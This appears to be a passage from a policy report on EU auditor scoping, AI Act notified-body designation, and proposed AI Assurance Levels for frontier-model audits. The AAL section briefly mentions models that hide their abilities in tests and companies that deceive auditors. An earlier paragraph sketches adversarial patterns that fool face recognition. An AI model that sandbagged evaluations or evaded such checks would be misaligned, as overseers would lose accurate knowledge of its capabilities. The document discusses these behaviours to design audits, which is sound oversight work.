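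Under the scheme, the applicant chooses an assurance level, "substantial" or "high", and describes the product's intended use and the risks of that use. The certification body then checks that the level matches the risk. The levels are based on five grades of vulnerability testing, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the higher grades assume more capable attackers.

Every laboratory in the scheme needs accreditation, and so does every certification body. For the "high" level this is not enough. As ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, explained at a workshop for accreditation bodies, they must also meet specific requirements for technical competence, which a separate authorisation confirms. A laboratory has to show that it can do the following:

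- establish that a product has no known vulnerabilities
- check that the manufacturer has implemented up-to-date security functions correctly for the technology concerned
- test whether the product resists skilled attackers.

Deeper testing has become a separate competence that needs its own proof, as bank cards show. In a modest test, a laboratory might check that the card rejects a wrong PIN and look for published weaknesses in its software. But a skilled attacker might measure how much power the chip uses while it calculates and work out the secret key from the pattern, or fire a laser at the chip to make it skip a security check. To find out whether these attacks succeed, the laboratory has to carry them out, which takes special instruments and people with practice in using them. A laboratory without these could test the card for another year and still miss the weakness.

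That competence also depends on the kind of product. The European Commission recognises two "technical domains" in which laboratories commonly test at the top two grades: smart cards and similar devices, and "hardware devices with security boxes". The latter, such as payment terminals and smart meters, rely on a casing that resists physical attack. A laboratory must prove additional abilities for each domain in which it wants authorisation. For smart cards, ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of smart cards and similar devices* (2024) sets out the knowledge, skills, equipment and methods that a laboratory needs to conduct the relevant attacks.

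*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists separate laboratory requirements and attack documents for each of the two domains. It updated both attack documents, partly because technology and threats had changed, so an authorised laboratory has to keep learning new attacks.

At the scheme's top levels, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, a certifier may normally issue a certificate only if a specific evaluation method exists for that kind of product. Certification bodies that work at the "high" level, and their laboratories, undergo peer assessments, which check that they work to the same standard as others.

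The EUCC shows that an authority can scope auditors by level, but it does not refute MDCG's position. The Commission tied the "high" level to a list of attacks, and of products on which a laboratory can demonstrate them. A laboratory without the authorisation has not proved that it has these skills. The restriction "excluding class III devices" is not tied to any comparable list.

The same approach would suit some AI systems. For example, a wanted person might try to evade a camera system that identifies faces in a crowd. An auditor could run a simple test with sunglasses and a hat, or a deeper one by computing a pattern that makes the system mistake the wearer for someone else and printing it on a scarf. The deeper test requires experience of attacking neural networks, which an applicant could prove in a practical trial. An auditor could hold AIB 0201 for remote identification and AIH 0204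 for images without ever having attacked a neural network. Some of the work may go to security specialists anyway, because a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

The approach suits the sepsis model less well. Nobody is trying to trick it, so a deeper assessment would mostly mean covering more hospitals and patients and studying more closely how staff respond to alerts. That would take more time and data, but much the same skills as a shallow assessment. A deeper assessment is most likely to require new skills when an opponent wants the test to fail.

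### Grading AI audits by assurance level

With the most capable general-purpose models, the opponent may be the company that hired the auditor. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, according to how confident they are in their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the most capable models (Fortune, January 2026).

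An AAL measures confidence in the audit, not the danger of the model, but Brundage and colleagues still use risk to choose between levels. They suggest a higher level where stakeholders are more worried or the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. AAL-1 would be the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 would be the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

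| Level | Time and access | What the auditor must newly be able to do | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a system and switch off some safeguards | Test for dangerous capabilities; try to make the system misbehave | One organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, plus logs, records and staff | Repeat the company's tests; detect a model that hides its abilities; compare written policy with practice | One or more accredited organisations, possibly with subcontractors for fields such as security or biosafety |
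| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models | Study what happens inside models; track computing power to find undisclosed training | Several accredited auditors, with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; includes hardware and unannounced inspections | Test chips for tampering; verify records cryptographically | Accredited lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement |

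An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The levels differ in the expertise they require as well as in time and money. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Reaching that conclusion takes people who understand cyberattacks. At AAL-3, the auditor might conclude that the company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size. This takes people who can compare a data centre's records with the computing power it must have used, and they may know nothing about cyberattacks.

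The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but largely assume that the company is honest. Auditors at the upper two levels also look for deliberate deception. This resembles the step to "high" in the EUCC, except that the skilled opponent may now control the evidence. An AAL-2 auditor must already check for a similar problem in the model itself, which may perform worse in tests than it could.

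Higher levels also demand more independence. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 it also needs income from a range of sources, and staff must wait before moving between the auditor and the companies it audits. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Risk is a sensible basis for these rules because they do not depend on technical knowledge, and an auditor should depend less on a company's fees when that company could gain more by hiding a problem.

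Knowing an auditor's level is still not enough to choose one. An auditor might do excellent AAL-2 work on cyberattacks but be unable to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an accreditation programme with "tiered certifications and specialty endorsements". Such a programme would resemble the EUCC, which combines level and domain, and would suit a field where evaluators already specialise by type of harm.

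Another difficulty is that each level combines depth with breadth. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, while an AAL-3 audit in principle covers everything the company does, including its computing hardware and management. A small laboratory might be among the world's best at studying the internals of models and still be unable to do an AAL-3 audit alone. Under the proposal, a lead auditor would hire specialists like this as subcontractors. An accreditor would then do best to assign the level to the lead auditor and the endorsements to the specialists, and to test separately whether the lead auditor can judge the specialists' work.

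The upper levels are also largely untried. The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as possibly achievable in 2027 if significant investment began soon. An accreditor cannot test whether an applicant has mastered methods that nobody has developed. The EUCC's rule on evaluation methods would help by preventing an auditor from advertising AAL-4 before anyone knew how to do it. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business if audits became routine.

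### What product risk classes miss

Any scope based on risk also depends on the risk being classified correctly. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the AI Act often misclassifies the risk of AI in products because it borrows its classification from product laws. The AI counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers wrote most of those laws without AI in mind and sorted products by features such as the size of a boat or how far a medical device enters the body. A manufacturer can therefore add AI that makes a product more dangerous without changing its class.

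For example, the maker of a small boat for sheltered waters may assess its design without a notified body. If the maker adds an AI system that steers around swimmers, the boat stays in the same category, so the AI is not high-risk under the Act, even though a mistake could kill someone. Jacobs and colleagues find this surprising because, according to the Act's preamble, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, and because commenters raised the problem when the Act was a draft.

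If an authority defined an auditor's scope by these classes, the scope would have the same gap. Suppose a notified body may assess hearing aids up to class IIa, the second-lowest main class and the usual one for hearing aids. A manufacturer then replaces the conventional sound filter with a neural network that selects which noises to suppress. The hearing aid stays in class IIa, so the notified body may still assess it. But its reviewers may never have tested a neural network and might not think to check whether the device suppresses a fire alarm. RISE's scope has this weakness because it limits the software code only by risk class.

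A few laws partly close the gap. The machinery law has a rule on "self-evolving" safety functions, and Jacobs and colleagues report that device law has similar arrangements. But the machinery rule may not cover a model that stays fixed after training, and most of the other product laws have no similar rule.

Jacobs and colleagues are much less critical of the requirements for auditors, which they consider generally well suited to AI. Where the preferred accreditation standard covers only management systems, the auditor must also prove that it knows the product. Their article is therefore evidence against the risk classes and scopes that use them, but not against the competence of existing auditors.

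The July 2026 amendments have made parts of the article out of date. It appeared on 17 July, nine days after the date of the new law. Notified bodies must now examine both the company's organisation and the AI system, as Jacobs and colleagues had urged. Machinery will also get its own AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues had used machinery law as their main example of a product law that partly closes the gap.

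The amendments also support a legal argument made by Jacobs and colleagues. Read literally, the original Act could mean that AI in a product was never high-risk if the product's maker could skip the notified body by applying official standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that such AI should still count as high-risk. The amended text appears to rest on the same reading, since it lets manufacturers of high-risk products still choose to rely on standards.

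Their main criticism still applies. The amendments clarified what counts as a safety component, mainly to stop the high-risk tier from growing too wide. The condition that the product's own law must require an outside assessment remains, so the AI in the small boat is still outside that tier. The European Parliament and Council changed this condition only to exclude more products, such as some radio equipment.

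The AI Act may soon rely even more on product laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already protects people at least as well. If Jacobs and colleagues are right that most of these laws do not address the risks AI adds, the Commission should find few such cases.

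## Why designation takes years

An authority may define an auditor's scope by technique, domain or risk, but the auditor cannot work within that scope until the authority designates the auditor. Designation under the Medical Device Regulation takes an average of 1,041 days, almost three years, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the EU's medical device laws. Under the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, it takes 1,166 days.

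By October 2025, authorities had designated 51 notified bodies for medical devices, 45 of which had already held designations under the directives that the regulation replaced. Many of these organisations will now also have to seek designation under the AI Act.

### One application from filing to decision

An auditor that wants to assess medical software, such as the chest-scan program, applies to the designating authority in its own country and lists the codes it wants, including MDA 0315. MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) describes the next steps and estimates that they take 20 months.

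| Step | Who acts | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | National authority | 1 month |
| Review the documents and write a preliminary report | National authority | 3 months |
| Appoint a joint assessment team, which studies the file | Commission and joint team | 3.5 months |
| Prepare and carry out the on-site assessment | Authority and joint team | 1 month |
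| Write a plan to correct the faults found | Applicant | 3 months |
| Review the plan | Authority, then joint team | 3 months |
| Correct the faults, check the corrections and write the final report | Applicant and authority | 3 months |
| Give opinions and decide | Joint team, MDCG, then authority | 2.5 months |

The authority's preliminary report must show that the application is good enough to justify a visit. After receiving the report, the Commission proposes a joint assessment team, usually two of its own experts and two from other member states. It selects the national experts for their languages and their knowledge of the devices in the requested scope. Countries with many notified bodies do not necessarily supply many experts, which may make the teams harder to staff.

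The visit normally involves 40 hours of assessment. On the last day, the authority presents a list of non-compliances, meaning requirements the applicant does not yet meet. For example, the software auditor's records might not explain why it considers a certain engineer competent for MDA 0315. The auditor would have to propose a correction, wait for the authority and the joint team to review it, and then prove it had made the correction.

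The authority then recommends a scope, which need not include every code the auditor asked for. After the joint team and MDCG have given their views, the authority decides on the scope and enters it in NANDO, the EU's database of notified bodies. The other member states and the Commission have a period to object. The auditor may start work the day after the entry is published.

### Where the extra time goes

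The slowest step is getting from the visit to an approved plan for correcting the faults. The European Commission found that this took applicants and authorities a median of 245 days, about twice MDCG's estimate of roughly four months. The next slowest step, from the joint team's opinion on the plan to the authority's final report, took a median of 197 days, also about twice the estimate.

The Commission points out that the joint team takes no part in either step. However, the Commission usually supplies half of each team, so it has some interest in attributing the delay to steps that don't involve the team. The whole process took a median of 1,022 days, which leaves about 580 for the other steps, compared with roughly 400 in MDCG's estimate. Subtracting medians gives only a rough answer, but the steps that involve the joint team probably ran late too.

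### The timeline since 2017

The Commission published the scope codes two days before authorities began to accept applications. About 20 notified bodies were due to apply on the first day, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Commission Issues A Last-Minute Implementing Regulation For Notified Bodies*. The numbers of correction plans in the table below come from *3 more notified bodies to be designated soon*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The July 2023 count comes from GMP Compliance's *Notified Body Survey on Certificates and Applications under the Medical Devices/IVD Regulation*.

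| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The EU adopts the Medical Device Regulation |
| 24 November 2017 | The Commission publishes the codes |
| 26 November 2017 | Applications open |
| January 2019 | The British arm of BSI receives the first designation |
| May 2019 | Applicants have submitted 13 plans to correct faults, counting devices and diagnostics together |
| Early 2020 | The number of plans reaches 24 |
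| April 2020 | The EU postpones the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 |
| March 2023 | The EU gives devices with certificates under the old directives until December 2027 or December 2028, depending on their risk |
| July 2023 | 39 bodies hold designations for devices, diagnostics or both |
| October 2025 | 51 bodies hold designations for devices, and 12 more applications are pending |

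In early 2020, Stella Kyriakides, then the EU's health commissioner, expected 20 designations by the end of March. The number later rose in bursts. When it stood at 37, Citeline's *Another Notified Body Designation Coming Down The Line Under The EU MDR* predicted one more designation soon and then another gap.

The EU set manufacturers a deadline before it knew when there would be enough notified bodies to certify their products, and had to postpone it repeatedly. It staggered the last extension by risk class partly to spread out the notified bodies' work. By October 2024, manufacturers had applied for 28,069 certificates under the regulation and notified bodies had issued 10,554. The transition is now due to end 11 years after the first auditors could apply for designation. The shortage of notified bodies took most of a decade to end, judging by the European Commission's report that manufacturers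 and others no longer see their number as a main problem.

### Codes, stricter rules and the pandemic

The scope codes probably caused little of this delay. Their late publication may have held up the first applicants for a few weeks, because they needed the codes to finish their forms. But the 1,041 days presumably run from the application, so they would not include any time lost before it. Authorities also granted notified bodies 92% of the device codes they applied for, although some bodies may not have applied for codes they expected to be refused.

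Codes can still slow an application indirectly, because an applicant must have qualified people for each one. Assessors have far more qualifications to check when an applicant asks for 40 codes than when it asks for five. Most of the non-compliances concerned applicants' procedures and resources. But the underlying cause of the delay is the stricter staffing rules, because without codes the assessors would still have to find out which devices each reviewer understood.

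The EU made these rules stricter after several scandals. The best known involved Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. The Commission concluded that countries differed too much in how they designated and supervised notified bodies. The EU introduced clearer binding rules on designation in 2013 and tightened them further in the 2017 regulation.

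Some of the delay therefore comes from checks that the EU wanted. However, the breast-implant case does not show that more precise scopes would have helped. The company departed from what its notified body had approved, so even an expert on implants could have missed the fraud by trusting the documents. Better supervision and unannounced inspections would address such fraud more directly.

The pandemic made on-site audits difficult and was one reason for the one-year postponement. Delays in designation were another, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a position paper from an association of technology companies. Those delays had begun well before the pandemic. The first official guide to the process already implied a 20-month wait, which Citeline's *EU Notified Body Designation Process* called "sobering reading" for companies.

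Three figures help to separate the causes:

- The procedure should take about 20 months even if everyone keeps to MDCG's estimates.
- The most recent body to complete it needed 745 days, or between 24 and 25 months.
- The average is about 34 months.

The first figure results mostly from the stricter rules. The four or five months between the first and second figures are probably due to slow corrections and uneven national practice, since the number of non-compliances varies widely between countries. The pandemic, inexperience and the large number of bodies that applied at once must each account for part of the remaining ten months.

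### Widening a scope later

A notified body that wants to add a code has to repeat the whole designation process. The European Commission calls this burdensome and reports that authorities had completed only three of the nine requests made under the two regulations. The other six may have been recent, but few bodies seem willing to apply.

Notified bodies have a good reason to want wider scopes. In a survey covering 1,149 refused applications from manufacturers, 55% were refused because the device was outside the notified body's scope. RISE would need a new designation process to assess heart-lung bypass pumps, even if it had just hired a team that had worked on them for years.

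Notified bodies undergo a complete reassessment three years after notification and every four years after that. If a reassessment leads the authority to recommend a different scope, the authority must still follow the procedure for changing a designation. Applicants therefore have an incentive to request every code they might need at the start, including some for which their staff have little experience. This lengthens the first assessment and gives the authority more doubtful claims to check.

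The problem could be worse for AI, because new techniques appear faster than new kinds of implant. A notified body with AIH 0204, the AI Act code for image models, must apply again if its clients start building their products on general-purpose models, which come under AIH 0301. If the new application took two years, the clients might have replaced those models before the body could assess them. The AI Act does not require a joint team for such a change, so the process may be much quicker, but authorities would need to limit their review to the new technique. They have no reason to re-examine the body's independence each time it adds another kind of model.

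### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act's designation procedure has fewer steps than the one for medical devices. No joint team visits the applicant, and no group like MDCG gives an opinion before the decision. This should save several months, but it also omits a check that the EU added because some countries were less strict. Even with joint teams, the number of non-compliances varies between countries, so differences between authorities could easily be greater under the AI Act.

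A shorter procedure does not help an auditor whose country has no authority ready to receive its application. By July 2026, almost a year after the rules on designation began to apply, the European Parliament and Council had acknowledged that delays in setting up national systems had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

The single application lets an organisation seek designation under the AI Act and a product law together, and is meant to save time with "the same level of scrutiny". It works only where the product law also provides for it. The EU wrote the device regulation before the AI Act, so it presumably has to amend that regulation before the single application can cover devices.

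The single application would help new auditors most, since they would otherwise go through two procedures. But it could also delay them if the authorities issue both designations together, because an auditor could not receive its AI scope until the joint team and MDCG had finished with the device scope. An existing device body has already passed that stage and mainly needs to prove its competence in AI.

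Existing product bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation, 187 days before the requirements for AI in products take effect. At the pace of the most recent device designation, a body that applied on the last day would receive its AI scope in February 2030. To receive it by August 2028 at that pace, the body would have had to apply by 19 July 2026, about a week before the AI codes became law.

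These dates show how long designation can take, but they don't predict how long it will take under the AI Act, whose procedure is simpler. Even so, bodies have a reason to wait until close to the January deadline, because a body that can use its interim power to assess AI in the meantime gains little by applying early, when authorities are still learning the codes. If many bodies wait until the last few weeks, the authorities will face the same kind of queue as in November 2017. A body that misses the deadline can still apply later, according to the preamble to the amendments, but presumably could not assess high-risk AI until it was designated.

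Team-NB argued in May 2026 that the timetable was already too tight. In its best case, procedures would start in early 2027. A February start would leave 18 months to designate the notified bodies and assess the devices. For most devices, a new certificate covering both the product and the quality management system takes 13 to 24 months, which would leave at most five months for designation. Team-NB complained that lawmakers had let almost two years pass "largely unused" and had then added only one year.

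Team-NB has an interest in making designation look difficult, since its members would prefer to rely on their existing designations. Its forecast of a "failed implementation" for medical devices is too strong, because devices already on the market are largely exempt and so not every manufacturer will need an assessment in August 2028. But the arithmetic is sound for new devices, unless the interim power lasts long enough to cover them.

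### How many device bodies want an AI scope

In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE reported that only about 20 of 44 device bodies planned to seek designation under the AI Act. It took the figure from Politico, which attributed it to Team-NB, and the figure doesn't show how many bodies had applied. The total of 44 is also lower than the 51 device bodies the Commission counted a few months later, perhaps because it was older or did not cover every body. DIGITALEUROPE used the figure to argue that the AI Act should not apply directly to medical devices.

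The figure is plausible, but bodies' plans have probably changed since. In June 2025 they did not know which codes they would have to apply for, whether the deadlines would move or whether devices would remain directly under the AI Act. The July 2026 amendments settled all three questions. With the extra time, some hesitant bodies may apply, while others may decide that their clients make too few AI devices to justify the cost.

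If Team-NB's estimate of an early 2027 start is right, no bodies have yet been designated under the AI Act. In October 2025, Team-NB told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could delay new products and "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). Twenty bodies might be enough if they were the largest ones and covered most kinds of device. But if none of the 20 held the code for active implants, the maker of an AI-controlled pacemaker would have no notified body to assess it. A count of designated bodies is therefore less useful than a count for each combination of device code and AI code.

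### What the revision of the device regulations would change

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the device and diagnostics regulations. Notified bodies had been preparing for this since the summer. Team-NB (2025) reports that its members and non-members set up joint task forces on several topics, including the codes and designation.

The part of the proposal that matters most for AI scopes would amend the AI Act's list of product laws, as the title of the European Commission's accompanying paper, *Cost-savings* (2025), indicates. The Commission wanted to move medical devices and diagnostics from Section A of that list to Section B, where machinery is now. Lawmakers kept them in Section A when they negotiated the July 2026 amendments, but the device proposal is separate legislation and could reopen the question.

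A move to Section B would spare device bodies a second designation, so the January 2028 deadline would no longer matter to them. Manufacturers would face much the same AI requirements, which the EU would write into device law. But authorities would no longer use AIP 0111 or the technique codes for device bodies, and would have to judge their competence in AI through the device designation, in which MDA 0315 covers every kind of software. The move would save time, but it would also remove the only official record of which AI techniques a device body can assess, unless the EU added that information to the device codes.

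The Commission has separately adopted time limits for notified bodies' own assessments. They apply from 25 February 2027 and include rules on when they can be paused, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*. These limits should make waiting times more predictable for manufacturers, but they do not cover designation. Under the current device regulation, neither of the two slowest steps in designation has a fixed legal deadline. A deadline for the authority's final report would be easy to justify, since the authority controls much of that work, but a deadline for correcting faults would be riskier, because an applicant that lacks a qualified reviewer may need many months to find one.

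## Reviewer shortages and the cost of narrow scopes

A notified body with the right codes still needs a qualified reviewer who is available. Finer codes give better evidence of competence, but they divide the same reviewers into smaller groups, which makes it harder to find someone for a particular file. Paul Brooks, then executive director of RAPS, described this trade-off in 2017, when the Commission was consulting on the device codes. He wanted codes specific enough to demonstrate competence but practical enough for notified bodies to cover them all.

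### What the device regulation demands of a reviewer

Annex VII of the device regulation, *Requirements to be met by notified bodies*, sets the same basic threshold for product reviewers and site auditors. Both need a degree in a relevant subject, such as medicine, pharmacy or engineering, and four years of professional experience with healthcare products or in related activities. Product reviewers must have spent two of those years on the device, the technology or the scientific questions under assessment, and site auditors must have spent two in quality management.

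These rules make it hard to recruit AI specialists from other industries. An engineer who has spent six years building image models for online shops may know more about neural networks than anyone at the notified body, but would probably lack the required experience with healthcare products. The body can authorise someone who does not fully meet the criteria only in exceptional cases, and must justify the decision to its authority.

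Experience inside a notified body can also count. MDCG's guideline is five full assessments of technical documentation under the relevant code, spread over at least two years. Because assessments are counted per code, splitting a code divides a reviewer's past assessments among the new codes. A reviewer who has assessed five conventional programs and two neural networks has enough experience for a general software code, but not for a separate machine-learning code.

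MDCG expects notified bodies to hire mostly from industry, which creates conflicts of interest. For three years, new reviewers cannot assess products from a former employer or its corporate group, and they can never assess a device they helped design. In a field with only four or five manufacturers, these rules may bar the best-qualified person from much of the work.

MDCG expects a notified body to have two authorised people, instead of one, for each code and role by the time of its reassessment, partly because assessment team members have to rotate. Small bodies will find this difficult. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), the median member employs the equivalent of 22 full-time assessment staff, although a few large bodies raise the mean to 91. One person can hold several codes, but must meet the criteria for each.

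### What the surveys show

The Commission pays for regular surveys of all notified bodies for devices and diagnostics. The figures below come from two rounds of the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Staff numbers are full-time equivalents and cover devices and diagnostics, while the other rows cover devices only.

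| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who carry out assessments | 4,897 | December 2025 |
| Contractors among them | 1,132 | December 2025 |
| Staff with relevant clinical expertise | 854 | December 2025 |
| Notified bodies that accept new clients | 48 of 52 | December 2025 |
| Applications received since designation | 31,902 | February 2026 |
| Certificates issued | 18,010 | February 2026 |
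| Applications refused | 989 | February 2026 |

The gap between applications and certificates is not a backlog, because almost 10,000 of the applications are for changes to existing certificates, manufacturers have withdrawn others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

Waiting times are still long. Of the 39 bodies that had issued new certificates covering both a product and its quality management system, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months and another 31% took 19 to 24. These periods start when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, which happens within two months of the application in about two thirds of cases.

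More reviewers would shorten only part of the assessment. In an earlier round of the survey, summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, the file was with the manufacturer for 58% of the time on average. At that rate, an 18-month assessment would include about ten months of waiting for the manufacturer. Incomplete files are one cause, since only 14 of the 52 bodies consider more than half of their submissions complete.

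Notified bodies now deny that they are short of staff. Team-NB (2026) reports that its members had to lay people off in 2025. The number of employed assessors fell by 8% and the number of contractors by 21%, and Team-NB calls its members' technical staff "overstaffed". It attributes this to manufacturers suspending applications while they wait for the device regulations to be revised.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute reports milder figures for all 53 bodies. In the second half of 2025, their employed assessment staff grew by 4% while contractors fell by 11%, which left the total almost unchanged. The two surveys cover different bodies and periods, so both could be right. Team-NB has an interest in showing that its members are not to blame for delays, but the members have no obvious reason to invent layoffs. The surplus could disappear quickly if manufacturers resume their applications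 once lawmakers vote.

### Where specialists are scarce

An overall surplus can hide a shortage in one field. Medtech Insight's *The Good And Bad News* points out that how long a product's review takes depends mostly on capacity in its own product area. The outlet has also reported that more than 20 notified bodies offer 80% of the device-related codes, which leaves 20 or fewer for each of the remaining codes.

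In the February 2026 data, notified bodies that refused applications cited the limits of their own scope 156 times and insufficient resources only 30 times. Scope looks like the bigger obstacle, but the two reasons overlap, since a body often lacks a code because it has no one qualified to hold it. A body with too few reviewers may also accept an application and let it wait, so the application is never counted as a refusal.

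The surveys cannot show how many reviewers each specialism has. The institute counts the bodies that have issued certificates under each device code, but 20 bodies could have 20 reviewers between them or 200. It also does not break down waiting times by code. Only 17 of the 53 bodies have a system that can provide data on certification timelines. The data should improve, since the European Commission's new rules require notified bodies to monitor the duration and cost of assessments from 25 May 2027.

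Data on AI are even more limited. Team-NB's members received 86 applications for medical devices with AI or machine learning in 2025, half as many as the year before, and issued 175 certificates. The survey does not divide these devices by technique, so it cannot show whether reviewers of image models are scarcer than reviewers of text models. Specialists might be scarce even when demand is low, because 86 applications shared equally among the survey's 41 members come to about two a year for each member, too few to keep even one AI specialist busy.

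### Illustration 1: coverage

The AI Act's list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV*, has 14 vertical codes for products and biometric systems and 8 horizontal codes for techniques. Pairing each vertical code with each horizontal code gives 112 combinations, such as toys with generative AI.

Suppose there are 20 notified bodies, and each covers a given pair with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 20p bodies cover the pair. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^20, and the chance that exactly one does is 20p(1 − p)^19.

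| | p = 0.15 | p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bodies that cover the pair | 3 | 0.8 |
| Chance that no body covers it | 3.9% | 44% |
| Chance that exactly one body covers it | 14% | 37% |

A probability of 0.15 could arise if 30% of bodies hold the vertical code and half of those know the technique. The chance that no body holds the vertical code is 0.7^20, or 0.08%, and also requiring knowledge of the technique makes a gap almost 50 times as likely. If every pair had a probability of 0.15, about four of the 112 would have no notified body. A probability of 0.04 might apply to a rare pair, or to one that an authority has narrowed with a written condition. A manufacturer whose product falls under such a pair has an 81% chance of finding at most one notified body.

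The model overstates the problem in one respect, because some pairs hardly exist as products. Few cableways use AI that processes text, so a lack of notified bodies for that pair would harm almost nobody. But the assumption of independence probably makes rare pairs look better covered than they are. Notified bodies choose scopes with more clients, so many will cover medical devices with image models and few will cover unusual combinations. If all 20 were medical device bodies, they might not cover the toy codes at all.

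### Illustration 2: queues

Narrow scopes lengthen waits even when every specialism has a reviewer. If a notified body has six reviewers for AI devices, any of them can take the next file under a broad scope. Under narrow scopes, two might review only image models, two only text models and two only signal models, so only two can take any given file.

The standard queueing model assumes that files arrive at random, that the time a review takes follows an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones), and that reviewers take files in order of arrival. Let c be the number of reviewers who share a queue and ρ their load, meaning the fraction of their time that reviews take up. The average wait, measured in average review times, is

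C / (c × (1 − ρ)),

where C is the chance that a new file has to wait because every reviewer is busy. To find C, let a = cρ, let S be the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to c − 1, and let X = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ)). Then C = X / (S + X).

At 80% load the two arrangements work out as follows:

- For six interchangeable reviewers, a = 4.8, S = 79.1 and X = 84.9, so C = 0.518. The average wait is 0.518 / (6 × 0.2) = 0.43 review times.
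- For each separate pair, a = 1.6, S = 2.6 and X = 6.4, so C = 0.711. The average wait is 0.711 / (2 × 0.2) = 1.78 review times.

If a review takes three months, files wait a little over one month in the shared queue and more than five months in the separate ones, even with the same number of reviewers and the same amount of work. Separate queues are slower because a file for an image model may wait while both text reviewers have nothing to do.

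| Load | Six interchangeable reviewers | Three separate pairs | Six separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 1.78 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 9.3 | 19 |

If Team-NB is right about idle staff, its members may now be closer to the first row, where narrow scopes add little delay. The bottom row is more like the months before a legal deadline. Real reviews probably vary less in length than the model assumes, which would shorten all the waits. Applications that arrive in bunches would lengthen them. The model also gives each pair of reviewers an equal share of the work. If most new products used text models, the text reviewers would be overwhelmed while the others waited for files.

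### Errors under a wide scope

The queueing example favours broad scopes because it treats all six reviewers as equally good at everything. In practice, a reviewer who has to learn about image models during the assessment will work more slowly. If reviews by generalists take 15% longer, the load rises from 80% to 92% and the average wait rises to 1.9 times the original review time, slightly longer than with separate pairs. If they take 20% longer, the average wait is about 4.5 times the original review time. Pooling therefore saves time only if the reviewers are almost interchangeable.

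Generalists may also miss more faults, as the hidden shortcuts in the Covid-19 models suggest. None of the surveys measures how often this happens, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 10 of every 100 programs have a serious fault, and specialists miss one of them while generalists miss three. A broad scope then puts two more faulty programs on the market. If generalists work as fast as specialists, it also lets 90 sound programs reach patients about four months earlier. Many people would accept that exchange for a program that grades acne. But two more faulty versions of the chest-scan program could miss tumours for years, and a four-month delay is short by comparison.

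An authority should therefore draw a line between codes only where crossing it would cause many more errors. By that test, the line between written rules and machine learning is easier to justify than the lines between kinds of data.

In its 2025 proposal on the device regulations, Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, joined other bodies in asking the Commission to merge some device codes and delete others, and said that notified bodies would keep their competence. That is plausible if the merged codes require the same knowledge, but otherwise merging them would only make a shortage harder to see, because the same few specialists would be counted in a larger group.

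### Mixed teams and borrowed experts

In a mixed team, no one person has to know both the product and the technique. To cover all 112 pairs with individuals, the notified bodies would need people with 112 different combinations of knowledge. With teams, they need only 14 kinds of product specialist and 8 kinds of technique specialist, 22 in all. Notified bodies already staff device reviews this way.

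Teams work less well for faults that span two fields, such as the problem with antibiotic orders in the sepsis model, which a statistician and a doctor might both miss if they worked separately. Teams also use more staff time per file, and a report cannot be finished until its slowest contributor is done. If two specialists are each free 20% of the time, and their schedules are independent, both are free at once only 4% of the time.

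Subcontracting lets a small body use specialists it doesn't have enough work to employ full-time. Contractors already make up 23% of assessment staff. But Annex VII allows a notified body to subcontract only parts of an audit or product review, and it may not subcontract auditing to another certification organisation. As under the AI Act, it also needs enough competence of its own to judge the expert's work, so it cannot rely on subcontractors in a field where it has no expertise.

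Borrowing experts also does not create more of them. If five notified bodies have contracts with the same specialist in speech models, all five may have the code in their scopes even though only one person can do the work. Independence rules shrink the pool further, because an expert who advises manufacturers on designing such devices is not allowed to assess them.

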